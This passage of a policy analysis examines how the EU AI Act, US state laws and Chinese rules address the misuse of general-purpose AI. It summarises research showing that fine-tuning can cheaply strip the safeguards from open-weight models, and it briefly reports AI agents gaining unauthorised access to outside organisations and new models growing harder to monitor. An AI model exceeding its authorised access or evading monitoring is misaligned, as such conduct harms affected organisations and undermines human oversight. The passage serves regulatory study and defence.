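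Companies have reasons to hesitate before letting assessors in. An assessor may learn trade secrets and later go to work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before such a move, which they compare to a US rule that bars certain senior bank examiners, for one year, from taking paid work at banks they have supervised. Findings could also end up in court. While assessment is voluntary, a company that lets assessors in takes on legal and reputational risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. One suggested remedy, an exit clause allowing the company to withdraw before publication, might persuade nervous companies to take part, but the public would then hear mainly about the assessments that went well.

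A legal duty to take part would remove the advantage of staying out. The Code requires outside tests of the model but does not require resident assessors. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it, which is closer to a financial audit.

### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties through the AI Office. 高 lists the powers by article:

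| Article | Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | To assess whether a provider complies |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | When the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Order changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Where necessary; an order to reduce risk needs a serious concern that an evaluation has substantiated |
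| 101 | Fine the provider | For a deliberate or negligent breach |

Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to evaluate models on its behalf. Access can extend to the source code. Such an evaluation could settle the dispute between the two hypothetical laboratories, because the same team could run the same test on both models.

A fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 30% of its turnover. These are maximum amounts, and the Commission has to keep a fine proportionate.

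The Commission can fine a provider without proving that its model is dangerous. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request, or giving a false or misleading answer, is a separate ground for a fine. Without a published standard for acceptable risk, a regulator can prove that an answer is false much more easily than it can prove that a risk is unacceptable.

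The AI Office needs staff to use its powers, and its model evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began, according to Stan. If nine of them run tests in teams of three, and each team needs two months to test one model for one risk, the unit could complete 18 tests a year, enough to check four models for all four named risks. Anthropic alone released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September. The assumptions about team size and testing time are guesses, and contractors could add capacity, but the AI Office will clearly have to rely on providers' own reports for most models. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, as Mätzler reports.

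### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its 24 August requests to more than 30 providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. One set of questions covered the safety and security of the most advanced models. Another covered copyright and transparency and was aimed particularly at companies that had stayed out of the voluntary dialogues. The evaluation unit has 36 people, roughly one for each provider.

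Public attention went mostly to runaway agents rather than to criminals. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and a recent Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes his warning that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, and considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall over particular incidents.

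In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, all of which also bear on misuse. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, adds that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covers these incidents.

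The Commission went back to both companies in November. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By then it had not announced any fine or any restriction on a model. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged it to go further if necessary, with measures ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify those declarations.

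Three months of questions is not slow for a new regulator, and a court might overturn an order based on a weak case. But in its published questions, the AI Office has not asked any provider to show how much its model helps an attacker compared with an older model. It could ask this of every provider with a systemic-risk model, using the powers it already has.

### Should the standards be binding?

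Even a harmonised standard is, strictly speaking, voluntary, since a provider may prove compliance another way. If suitable standards fail to appear, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write common specifications itself. These are firmer, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own method as at least equivalent.

The best reason for a common test is that careful testing currently puts a provider at a competitive disadvantage. A company that gives skilled testers plenty of time will probably find more danger than one that does the minimum. It then has to add safeguards that annoy its customers, while its competitor can advertise a cleaner result. Requiring every provider to run the same test with the same effort would reduce this disadvantage. It would also give the AI Office a basis for rejecting an assessment that was competent but used a convenient baseline.

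The usual objection to a testing standard is that the science is too young. NIST's remark that practices are only beginning to emerge supports this, as does the industry's description of its own report as a snapshot. A standard written in 2023 would probably have compared each model with a search engine, tested it with single questions, and ignored agents. The European process takes so long that such a standard might have come into use just as it stopped being informative.

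The presumption of conformity makes a premature standard worse than useless. For example, a provider might pass a standard that tests only how much a model helps novices, and later evidence might suggest that the model greatly helps trained chemists. The AI Office would then have to overcome the presumption before it could act. Today the provider has to convince the Office, which is better for a regulator still learning what to look for.

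One concern is that large firms may end up writing the rules, because they can spare more staff for years of committee meetings. In a case before the European Ombudsman, the complainant had questioned the European Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and about the mix of experts in JTC 21. Another concern is that large firms can afford the tests more easily. In its request for high-risk standards, however, the Commission said it expected them to help small and medium-sized companies compete on equal terms. Small companies do benefit from knowing exactly what to do. But company size matters less for systemic-risk models than for most products, because a company that can pay for training that uses more than 10²⁵ operations can usually pay for a test. Smaller evaluation groups are more likely to struggle with the cost of taking part in standards work.

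These objections apply mainly to pass marks and fixed methods, and much less to common reporting rules. The AI Office could ask every signatory to describe the assumed attacker and report the hours of effort, the results against two baselines and the range of uncertainty. It could also ask each signatory to run one shared test for each named risk alongside its own tests. Each shared test could expire after 18 months unless the Office renewed it. The Act already requires the Office to encourage revisions of the Code, so these changes don't have to wait for CEN and CENELEC.

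Providers would also spend less on the expensive laboratory trials if they shared them. Detecting a doubling of the Boston trial's low success rate requires 430 people in each group, so four providers running separate trials would need 3,440 volunteers. A joint trial with one comparison group and one group for each model would need 2,150, and everyone would do the same task under the same rules. An annual trial would miss some models because providers release them at different times, but officials could at least compare the models tested.

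## What can the rules do about models that anyone can download?

The provider of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and its monitoring, bans and classifiers don't apply to copies that run on other people's computers. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) notes that once the files have spread widely, the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards.

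Publishing the weights undermines three of the four duties in Article 55. The provider can still evaluate the model before release, but it must also do nearly all of its risk reduction by then. It may hear about a serious incident only from the police or the news, and it has no conversation records to show what the model contributed. Protecting the weights from theft also has little point once they are public.

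The Commission's power to recall a model is similarly weak for open-weight models. If it ordered a recall, the provider could take down its own download page, but copies would remain on other sites and on users' computers. According to Stan, the Commission can also evaluate models before release. Only an order made at that stage could keep an open-weight model's weights away from attackers.

### Open models keep the Article 55 duties

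The AI Act has looser rules for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk. Article 53(2) exempts providers from most documentation duties if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information on the model's architecture and use. This exception "shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks". Article 55 contains no open-source exception. The European Commission's FAQ confirms that providers of models with systemic risk must meet every obligation, whether or not the model is open-source.

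In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission interprets these rules as requiring a provider to assess and reduce systemic risk continuously over the model's whole lifecycle, which starts with the main training run and includes the time when people are using the model. After release, the provider of an open-weight model can keep assessing the risk but has few ways to reduce it.

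The Code of Practice partly addresses this problem. Signatories are expected to use safeguards that withstand attackers who train the model further, and to take account of how they release the model. Refusal training might therefore be adequate for a hosted model but not for a downloadable version of it.

A provider can't avoid the duties by making its model safer, because the European Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to exclude a model from the systemic-risk category. A company that removes dangerous material from the training data can count this towards its duty to reduce risk, but it still has to do the assessment.

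### When a modifier becomes a provider

A downstream modifier is someone who changes another provider's model, for example by training it further. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, and the original has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

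Removing safeguards takes far less computation than the threshold. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and took 10²⁵ operations to train, and someone trains it further on ten million tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the modification takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold is more than half a million times higher. The Commission expects few modifications to meet it at present.

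The computation test is therefore a poor measure of the change that matters most for misuse. Someone who removes the refusals from a dangerous model may greatly increase its systemic risk while using hardly any computation. Because the guidelines call the test "indicative", the Commission could argue that such a person has become a provider anyway. But the Commission's FAQ is stricter, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they exceed the one-third threshold. The Commission says its approach may change as technology and the market evolve.

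Even a revised test might miss many of these people. The Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the supplier charges for them, and a hobbyist who uploads an altered model under a false name may not be engaged in commercial activity. If the hobbyist did count as a provider, the AI Office would still have to identify them.

In practice, the responsibility falls mostly on the original provider. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications above it would change the risk. By the same logic, a provider should be able to foresee smaller modifications, and the removal of safeguards is among the most predictable. The guidelines don't state this explicitly, but a risk assessment for an open-weight model would be hard to defend if it ignored versions without safeguards.

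### How easily safeguards come off

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and the non-profit research group FAR.AI, tested whether the safeguards of open-weight models survive deliberate alteration. The researchers tried nine kinds of alteration on 21 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They scored the models' replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether each reply complied and how specific and convincing it was. For every model, at least one alteration produced a score above 0.74.

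The altered models also kept most of their abilities. Hossain and colleagues counted an alteration only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10%. Without that limit, some models appeared even more harmful but might have been too damaged to help an attacker much. Five of the 21 models were versions of one Llama model that researchers had strengthened against misuse, and these lost their safeguards too.

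The 21 models had at most eight billion parameters, although the team also tested models with 32 billion and 70 billion. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is also open-weight, has 2.8 trillion. Far fewer people can alter a model that large, because it takes expensive equipment. But one person with the equipment can publish the altered model for everyone else to download.

People who mean no harm can also weaken safeguards. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which further training on harmless material made models less likely to refuse. A bank that adapts an open model to its own documents could cause this without noticing, and under the one-third rule it would have no duty as a provider to check.

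Most attackers wouldn't need to alter a model themselves, because other people have already published altered versions. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) identified 8,608 repositories, or download pages, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by searching for words that suggest someone has weakened or removed a model's safeguards. The researchers then tested some of the models with unsafe requests about subjects such as crime and election disinformation. Unmodified models complied with 18.8% of the requests, and modified ones with 74.1% on average.

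Model size made little difference to compliance. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied at least as often as altered models with 70 billion. More than half of the models came in a file format designed for ordinary home computers. Altering a model can also be cheap. The researchers cite a team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200.

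The figure of 8,608 probably overstates the number of models altered to remove safeguards, since some of the search terms would also find models made for interactive fiction. The compliance rates cover only the selected models, and they measure how often those models complied, not how capable they were. The study is strong evidence that models with their safeguards removed are easy to get, but weaker evidence of how much they help with misuse.

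### Safeguards that survive a download

Developers have two main ways to protect a model they intend to publish. They can try to make its refusals harder to remove, or they can keep dangerous knowledge out of it.

Attempts to make refusals permanent have mostly disappointed. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that compared developers' claims with outside tests. Developers often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training (a step is one round of adjustments to the model's parameters), but outside testers found that even the best safeguards lasted only several hundred. Developers probably tend to test against the attacks they designed the safeguard to stop, while outsiders look for attacks the developers missed.

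Filtering the training data is more promising because an attacker then has to supply the missing material and train the model on it. In the filtering study by EleutherAI, Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats. But the researchers tested their own models, so the gap between developers' and outsiders' results is a reason for caution here too.

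### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried a form of filtering on a much larger model in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 that received much more training. The company first offered the model through its own apps on 23 October. It published the weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

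Moonshot noticed that its model kept getting better at hacking as training continued, though nobody had set out to teach it to hack. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks used later in training. Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

It then measured the effect with an internal test in which a model has to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

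| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

If the security material had not been removed, the new model would have solved 57.2 percentage points more of the tasks than its predecessor. Removing it reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. A model that understands code well enough to repair a flaw can often work out how to exploit it, so removing the security material while keeping the coding tasks was unlikely to remove the skill. Filtering may work better in biology, where some of the dangerous knowledge is more specialised and easier to separate from the rest.

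The removal also did little to limit what attackers can get, because DeepSeek's open model scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro. A developer that holds back a dangerous ability mostly disadvantages itself if its competitors don't do the same. A common rule could fix that if it applied to all the leading open developers.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It justifies releasing K3.1 Pro by pointing out that the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Few developers have stated a principle this clear. However, the closed models' providers can watch for hackers and ban them, so three months without a disaster doesn't show that the same ability is safe in a model that people can download and run unmonitored.

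Maier suggests that other developers of open and closed models could report the same comparison with and without the dangerous material. This would help regulators because it measures what the safeguard achieved, whereas most safety reports only describe the safeguard.

### If attackers switch models

Safeguards on hosted models lose part of their value if the attackers they stop can switch to a stripped model. To calculate the loss, suppose that safeguards stop a share *b* of attackers, that a share *m* of those switch to a stripped model, and that the stripped model is worth a fraction *q* of the hosted one.

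Count the help that each attacker would have got from the hosted model as 1. After the safeguards are in place, the attackers who get past them still receive 1 − *b* in total, and those who switch receive *b* × *m* × *q*. The total help falls by:

reduction = 1 − (1 − b) − bmq = b(1 − mq)

The figures in this table are invented:

| Stopped (b) | Of those, switch (m) | Worth of stripped model (q) | Reduction in help |
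|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 0.6 | 56% |
| 80% | 90% | 0.9 | 15% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.9 | 18% |
| 80% | 50% | 0.9 | 44% |
| 80% | 90% | 0.5 | 44% |

Better safeguards on hosted models can achieve little if most attackers switch to a stripped model that is nearly as good. In the second and third rows, stopping 95% of attackers instead of 80% adds only three percentage points to the reduction. Making stripped models harder to get or less useful achieves far more. With 80% of attackers stopped, lowering either *m* or *q* from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the reduction from 15% to 44%.

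Nobody has measured *m*. It may be low today, since the former Boko Haram members named hosted services and Tech Against Terrorism found almost no evidence that extremist groups used stripped models. But the former members also described refusals as manageable, so they had little reason to switch. Better safeguards on hosted models would give such groups a reason, so *m* could rise along with *b*.

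The calculation also leaves out people who start with a stripped model. Safeguards on hosted services do not affect them, and a careful criminal who knows that providers read flagged conversations may prefer a private copy.

### How far behind are open models?

The value of *q* depends largely on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Hossain and colleagues put the lag of the best open models at "only several months". In a British and American test published by NIST, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps of a simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models, which suggests a *q* of about 0.6 for hacking. This is only a guide, because an attack that stops halfway may achieve nothing.

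Suppose, for illustration, that the best model's usefulness to an attacker doubles every eight months. An open model four months behind is then about 71% as useful as the best one (2^(−4/8)), and one 12 months behind is about 35% as useful. With *b* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.9, the safeguards reduce the total help by 29% in the first case and 55% in the second.

Not all real tasks follow such a smooth curve. Older models already translate a weapon manual well, so *q* is close to 1 for that task however long the lag is. For a task that only the newest model can do, *q* is close to zero until an open model catches up, and then it jumps. In that case, the safeguards have an effect only during the lag, and defenders can use those months to repair their software or improve the screening of DNA orders.

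An attacker's equipment also limits which models they can run. Even when heavily compressed, to four bits per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 1.4 terabytes of memory. A model with 14 billion parameters takes up seven gigabytes, which fits on many laptops. A lone attacker who wants to run the model at home therefore has to use one much further behind than "several months" suggests. But a gang can rent large computers, and a criminal business could run a stripped version of the best open model and sell access to it.

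### Three possible rules

The most useful change would be to test an open-weight model after modifying it as an attacker could. Before publishing the weights, the provider would remove the model's refusals, train it further on dangerous material, and measure how much it helps an attacker. If the altered model exceeded the provider's own risk limit, the provider would have to remove more of the dangerous ability or keep the weights private. Outside testers should do at least part of this work because developers often overestimate their safeguards.

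The AI Office could ask for such tests under the existing rules, since the Code already requires safeguards to withstand hostile training. The main weakness is that a test uses the attack methods known at the time, while attackers can keep trying for years on weights that nobody can withdraw. Providers should therefore leave a larger safety margin for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

Another option is staged release, in which the provider first offers the model as a hosted service, watches how people try to misuse it, and publishes the weights later. Moonshot planned a gap of up to 12 days for K3.1 Pro, which is too short to learn much about plots that take months. If every leading open developer waited an extra six months, the lag in the illustration above would grow from four months to ten, and the reduction in help would rise from 29% to about 50%. The drawback is that researchers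 and small companies would also have to wait, and a developer that refused to take part could win them as customers.

Regulators could also give duties to the sites that host models. Under the guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's site is the provider, so the site has no provider duties for that model. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to respond to notices about illegal content, but a model without refusals is not obviously illegal. A new duty could require sites to remove or restrict dangerous models stripped of their safeguards. According to *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the top 5% of uploaders account for more than 60% of downloads, so a site could affect most downloads by acting on a few accounts.

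Uploaders could move to other sites or share the files directly, so removal would mainly stop people who don't look very hard. That would still lower *m* for impulsive attackers and novices. Removal would also affect researchers, who need stripped models to measure what a model can do and to develop better safeguards. Sites could give them access after an identity check. The European Commission already accepts user verification for open-source models, as long as it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

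### The case for open release

Much research on AI safety depends on open weights. Hossain and colleagues could not have altered 21 models without them, and outsiders who want to check a provider's claims about a closed model need the provider's permission. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, calls open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability" and says the weaknesses may not be unique to them. In covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, all four hosted services eventually produced attack plans, which supports her point that the weaknesses may extend beyond open models.

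Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders. A hospital or a small company can use one to inspect its own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review, without sending the code to anyone. This argument conflicts somewhat with Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material, because defenders looking for flaws need many of the same skills as attackers. Providers of closed models can offer those skills only to vetted defenders, though small organisations may not pass the vetting.

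Open models also limit the power of the few companies that can afford to train the best models. Businesses can adapt an open model without asking for permission or paying a dominant provider's prices. The Commission says the Act's open-source exemptions exist partly because open models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. Independence matters to governments too. When the US ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access. An agency running an open model on its own computers could not have been cut off in this way.

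A provider that underestimates the danger of a hosted model can fix the mistake within days, but with an open model the mistake is permanent. For most models, the benefits of openness clearly outweigh the possible harm, and the AI Act is right to give those models lighter duties. For the few that could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, the provider should have to show that the model is safe to publish even after an attacker has removed its refusals. Openness would still bring most of its benefits to research, competition and independence if such models were released a few months later or contained less knowledge about pathogens.

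## How far do the rules reach outside the European Union?

The provider of a general-purpose model, the attacker who misuses it, or the victim may be outside the EU. Most of the leading models come from the United States and China, and the Boko Haram members who described using such models had fought in and around Nigeria, where their victims also lived. The AI Act covers foreign providers fairly well, does not distinguish between attackers inside and outside the EU, and gives little protection to victims elsewhere.

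### When the provider is abroad

An American or Chinese company has the same duties as a French one once it places a model on the EU market. Before it does so, it must appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its documentation, keeps a copy and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the Office why. Article 54 exempts open-source models, except those with systemic risk.

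A representative gives the AI Office little more than an address in Europe and a contact who must answer its correspondence. The representative can't change a model's safeguards, and Article 101 provides for fines on providers but not on their representatives. Mätzler, whose firm sells representative services, lists appointing a representative among the preparations the AI Office now expects providers to have made.

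A model can also reach the Union market indirectly. Suppose a company in California supplies a model to a software firm in Brazil, which builds it into a product it sells in Spain. Under the Commission's guidelines, as Freshfields summarises them, the Californian company is generally the model's provider even if it has no European customers. If it has clearly excluded use of the model in the Union, the Brazilian firm becomes the provider instead, and would have to assess the systemic risks of a model it did not train and may not be able to inspect.

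A provider that only partly excludes the EU from its licence may still be subject to the rules. Meta's licence for Llama 4, its 2025 model family, grants no rights to people who live in the EU or companies based there, but lets Europeans use other companies' products built on the model. An American firm could therefore sell such a product in Europe with Meta's permission, so Meta would struggle to argue that it had kept the model off the EU market.

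Article 2, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, covers foreign providers of AI *systems* if someone uses the system's output in the Union, but it has no such clause for models. If a gang outside Europe broke into a German hospital with the help of a model that its provider offers only in Asia, Article 55 would not apply, because the model was never on the EU market. The clause on systems would add little, because an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system and its provider has mainly labelling duties.

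### When the attacker or the victim is abroad

Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce "systemic risks at Union level", including their sources, and doesn't limit those sources to people in the EU. A ransomware gang in Lagos can threaten a hospital in Lyon as easily as a local one can. A provider that switched off its safeguards for African users would therefore leave Europeans exposed to such attacks, and would probably be in breach of the article.

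The victim's location matters more, because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the Union market. Hacker and colleagues criticise the Act for tying systemic risk to harm in economic markets. The reference to the Union market also limits the concept geographically. A model could help an armed group kill many soldiers in north-east Nigeria without noticeably affecting the European economy.

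This restriction matters least for biological weapons and most for conventional ones. An epidemic that starts in West Africa can reach Europe within days, so a provider has to consider a biological attack wherever it might begin. A roadside bomb, by contrast, harms only the people near it. The rules therefore protect people outside the EU mainly from dangers that could also reach Europe.

The duty to report incidents may reach further. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a person's death, without specifying where it must occur. Read literally, the duty would require a provider to tell the AI Office if its model contributed to a death in Nigeria. A provider could argue that an EU law on the internal market was never meant to cover deaths on other continents. The literal reading is more useful to the AI Office, since an attack method that works in Nigeria may also work in Europe.

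### An armed group and two models

Suppose an armed group in north-east Nigeria subscribes to an American chatbot and asks for help with roadside bombs. After three weeks the provider bans the account. The group then downloads a Chinese open-weight model, runs it on its own computers, and kills 15 soldiers with a bomb. Both models are also available in the EU, and both have systemic risk.

| Authority | American chatbot | Chinese downloaded model |
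|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can demand information, order changes and fine the provider | Has the same powers over the developer, but can't recall the group's copy |
| US federal government | Can prosecute a company that knowingly serves a listed terrorist group | Has little hold over a developer in China |
| California | No duty under its AI law, which does not cover conventional bombs | Same |
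| China | No role | Its rules on AI services cover the public in mainland China, not users in Nigeria |
| Nigeria | Can prosecute the attackers, but needs American help to get the chat records | Can prosecute the attackers, but the developer has no chat records |

Although the Commission has the widest powers over both companies, it has the least reason to use them in this case. A conventional bombing in Nigeria is probably not a systemic risk at Union level, so neither company had to test for it. The Commission could ask the American provider whether it should have reported the deaths and whether its earlier answers contributed to the bomb.

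The strictest obligation on the American provider comes from terrorism law. The United States lists Boko Haram and the West African branch of Islamic State as foreign terrorist organisations, and knowingly providing services to either is a federal crime. Once the provider knows that a user belongs to one of these groups, it must stop serving them. But members rarely identify themselves, so a provider that doesn't look for them will seldom know they are there.

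After the group switches models, the developer has no record of what the group asks. If Nigerian soldiers later capture one of the group's laptops, they may find the model and the conversations on it, and will then know more about the misuse than the developer or any regulator. They have no obvious official way to pass this on to the European Commission. The EU AI Act Newsletter lists those who can prompt the Commission to act against a model provider: national market surveillance authorities, companies that build on the model, and the scientific panel. Foreign governments are not on the list. According to 高, any person or organisation can use the Commission's new complaints tool, so a Nigerian victims' group might get further than the Nigerian army.

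### Providers that stay out, wait or don't answer

A provider that keeps a model off the Union market has no obligations to the AI Office for that model. People in Europe may still reach the service by disguising their location, and attackers elsewhere can use it against European targets. Withholding the model therefore protects Europe only from attackers who are based there and don't try hard to get access.

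The AI Office must first establish which models are on the EU market, which is not always obvious. Cornelißen reports that journalists asked the Commission in September which versions of the models in the recent incidents were available in the EU, and it declined to say.

Delaying a European release has a similar effect for as long as the delay lasts. It can also deprive European authorities of a chance to prepare. In May, the headline of The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) was about pressure over Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, but the EU's cybersecurity agency did not get access to Mythos 5 until September, after negotiations. It is unclear whether the Commission could have demanded access sooner. Its enforcement powers began in August, and a model that a company supplies only to selected American organisations may not be on the Union market. The Commission would have a much better case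 if even one European company were a paying customer.

A provider that is on the market and ignores a request risks a fine, and eventually an order to withdraw the model. How much this frightens a company depends on what it has in Europe. Suppose a company makes €20 million a year in profit there, compliance would cost it €5 million, and the maximum fine is €60 million:

- If it complies, it keeps €15 million.
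- If it ignores the rules, has a 50% chance of the full fine, and has enough assets in the EU to pay, it can expect to lose €10 million (20 − 0.5 × 60).
- If the Commission could collect only a tenth of the fine, it can expect to keep €17 million (20 − 0.5 × 6).

In the last case, the company earns more by ignoring the rules than by complying, until the Commission orders the model off the market. That order would end the €20 million in profit, so for a company whose assets are all abroad, it is a stronger deterrent than a fine. Neither does much to deter a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing in Europe.

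In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The order could restrict the app, but not the copies of DeepSeek's models that people had downloaded.

### How Chinese developers have responded

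The large Chinese developers have mostly not signed the EU's voluntary codes. In August 2025 TechInformed found no Chinese company among the more than 25 first signatories of the Code of Practice. A year later about 190 organisations had signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had signed it but no major Chinese model developer had. The only Chinese-funded signatory it names is the computer maker Lenovo.

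Huxiu describes a dilemma for these companies. Seeking approval in Europe could conflict with Chinese limits on sending the most advanced models abroad, but staying away makes compliance more expensive and lets competitors shape the rules. The article is more reliable on the companies' motives than on the law, since it treats any advanced model with at least 70 billion parameters as having systemic risk, whereas the Act goes by the number of operations used in training.

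These developers may still be following the Act, since any of them could have sent the AI Office a complete risk assessment in confidence. Outsiders can't check, because the Commission does not publish such documents.

European companies are using more Chinese models. Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-design software, and that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% by switching to DeepSeek. The political risk of relying on US models is another reason, after the US order cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026.

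This demand gives Alibaba a reason to answer the AI Office's letters, since it has European customers to lose. But the same demand restrains the Office, because an order to withdraw a Qwen model would also hurt Siemens, and other European companies would object.

American legislators have a similar problem. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a US congressional report published in November, finds that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. It compares them with Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked well, and which Congress later paid to remove. A government that can't find these models in ordinary companies, which have contracts and software inventories an investigator could examine, has little chance of finding them in an armed group.

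### California, New York and China

Two American states have laws on the most capable models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with changes that the governor and the legislature agreed on before she signed the original bill in December 2025. China's Interim Measures have regulated generative AI services since August 2023.

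| | EU | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | Same training threshold and revenue limit | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China |
| Misuse they name | CBRN, large cyberattacks and mass manipulation (in the Code) | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight | Same | Content that incites terrorism, extremism or violence; users' illegal activity |
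| Minimum harm | Significant impact on the Union market | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | None |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days (in the Code) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Prompt reports of illegal content and users, with no number of days |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Depends on other Chinese laws |

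The state laws mainly require disclosure. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025) describes California's central requirement as publishing a framework that explains how a large developer applies safety standards. The developer must then follow that framework. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was removed in negotiations with the governor. Neither state gives a regulator the Commission's power to order a model off the market.

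The state laws also cover fewer models because their thresholds are higher. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have systemic risk in the EU unless its provider can show otherwise, but it falls below the threshold in both states. The fines differ even more. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, a 3% fine in the EU would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

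Both state laws would exclude much of the crime that investigators have documented, because they cover a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. In the extortion case that Anthropic reported, a criminal directed the model throughout, so the attack would probably fall outside the state definitions even if the damage had exceeded $1 billion. The EU Code has no such condition, so it is much better suited to cases where criminals use a model as a tool.

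California and the EU also measure uplift against different baselines. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, so its baseline is the internet. Hacker and colleagues prefer a reading of EU law in which the baseline is a less advanced model. On that reading, a new model that helps a novice far more than a search engine could, but hardly more than last year's model did, might pose a catastrophic risk under California law but no systemic risk under EU law.

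Of the four, only China's measures explicitly address individual users who break the law. A provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records and report to the authorities. The AI Act would place no such duty on a European provider that banned a user for planning a bombing. But Chinese law makes a good deal of political speech illegal, so the EU could not copy the provision without defining much more narrowly what providers should report.

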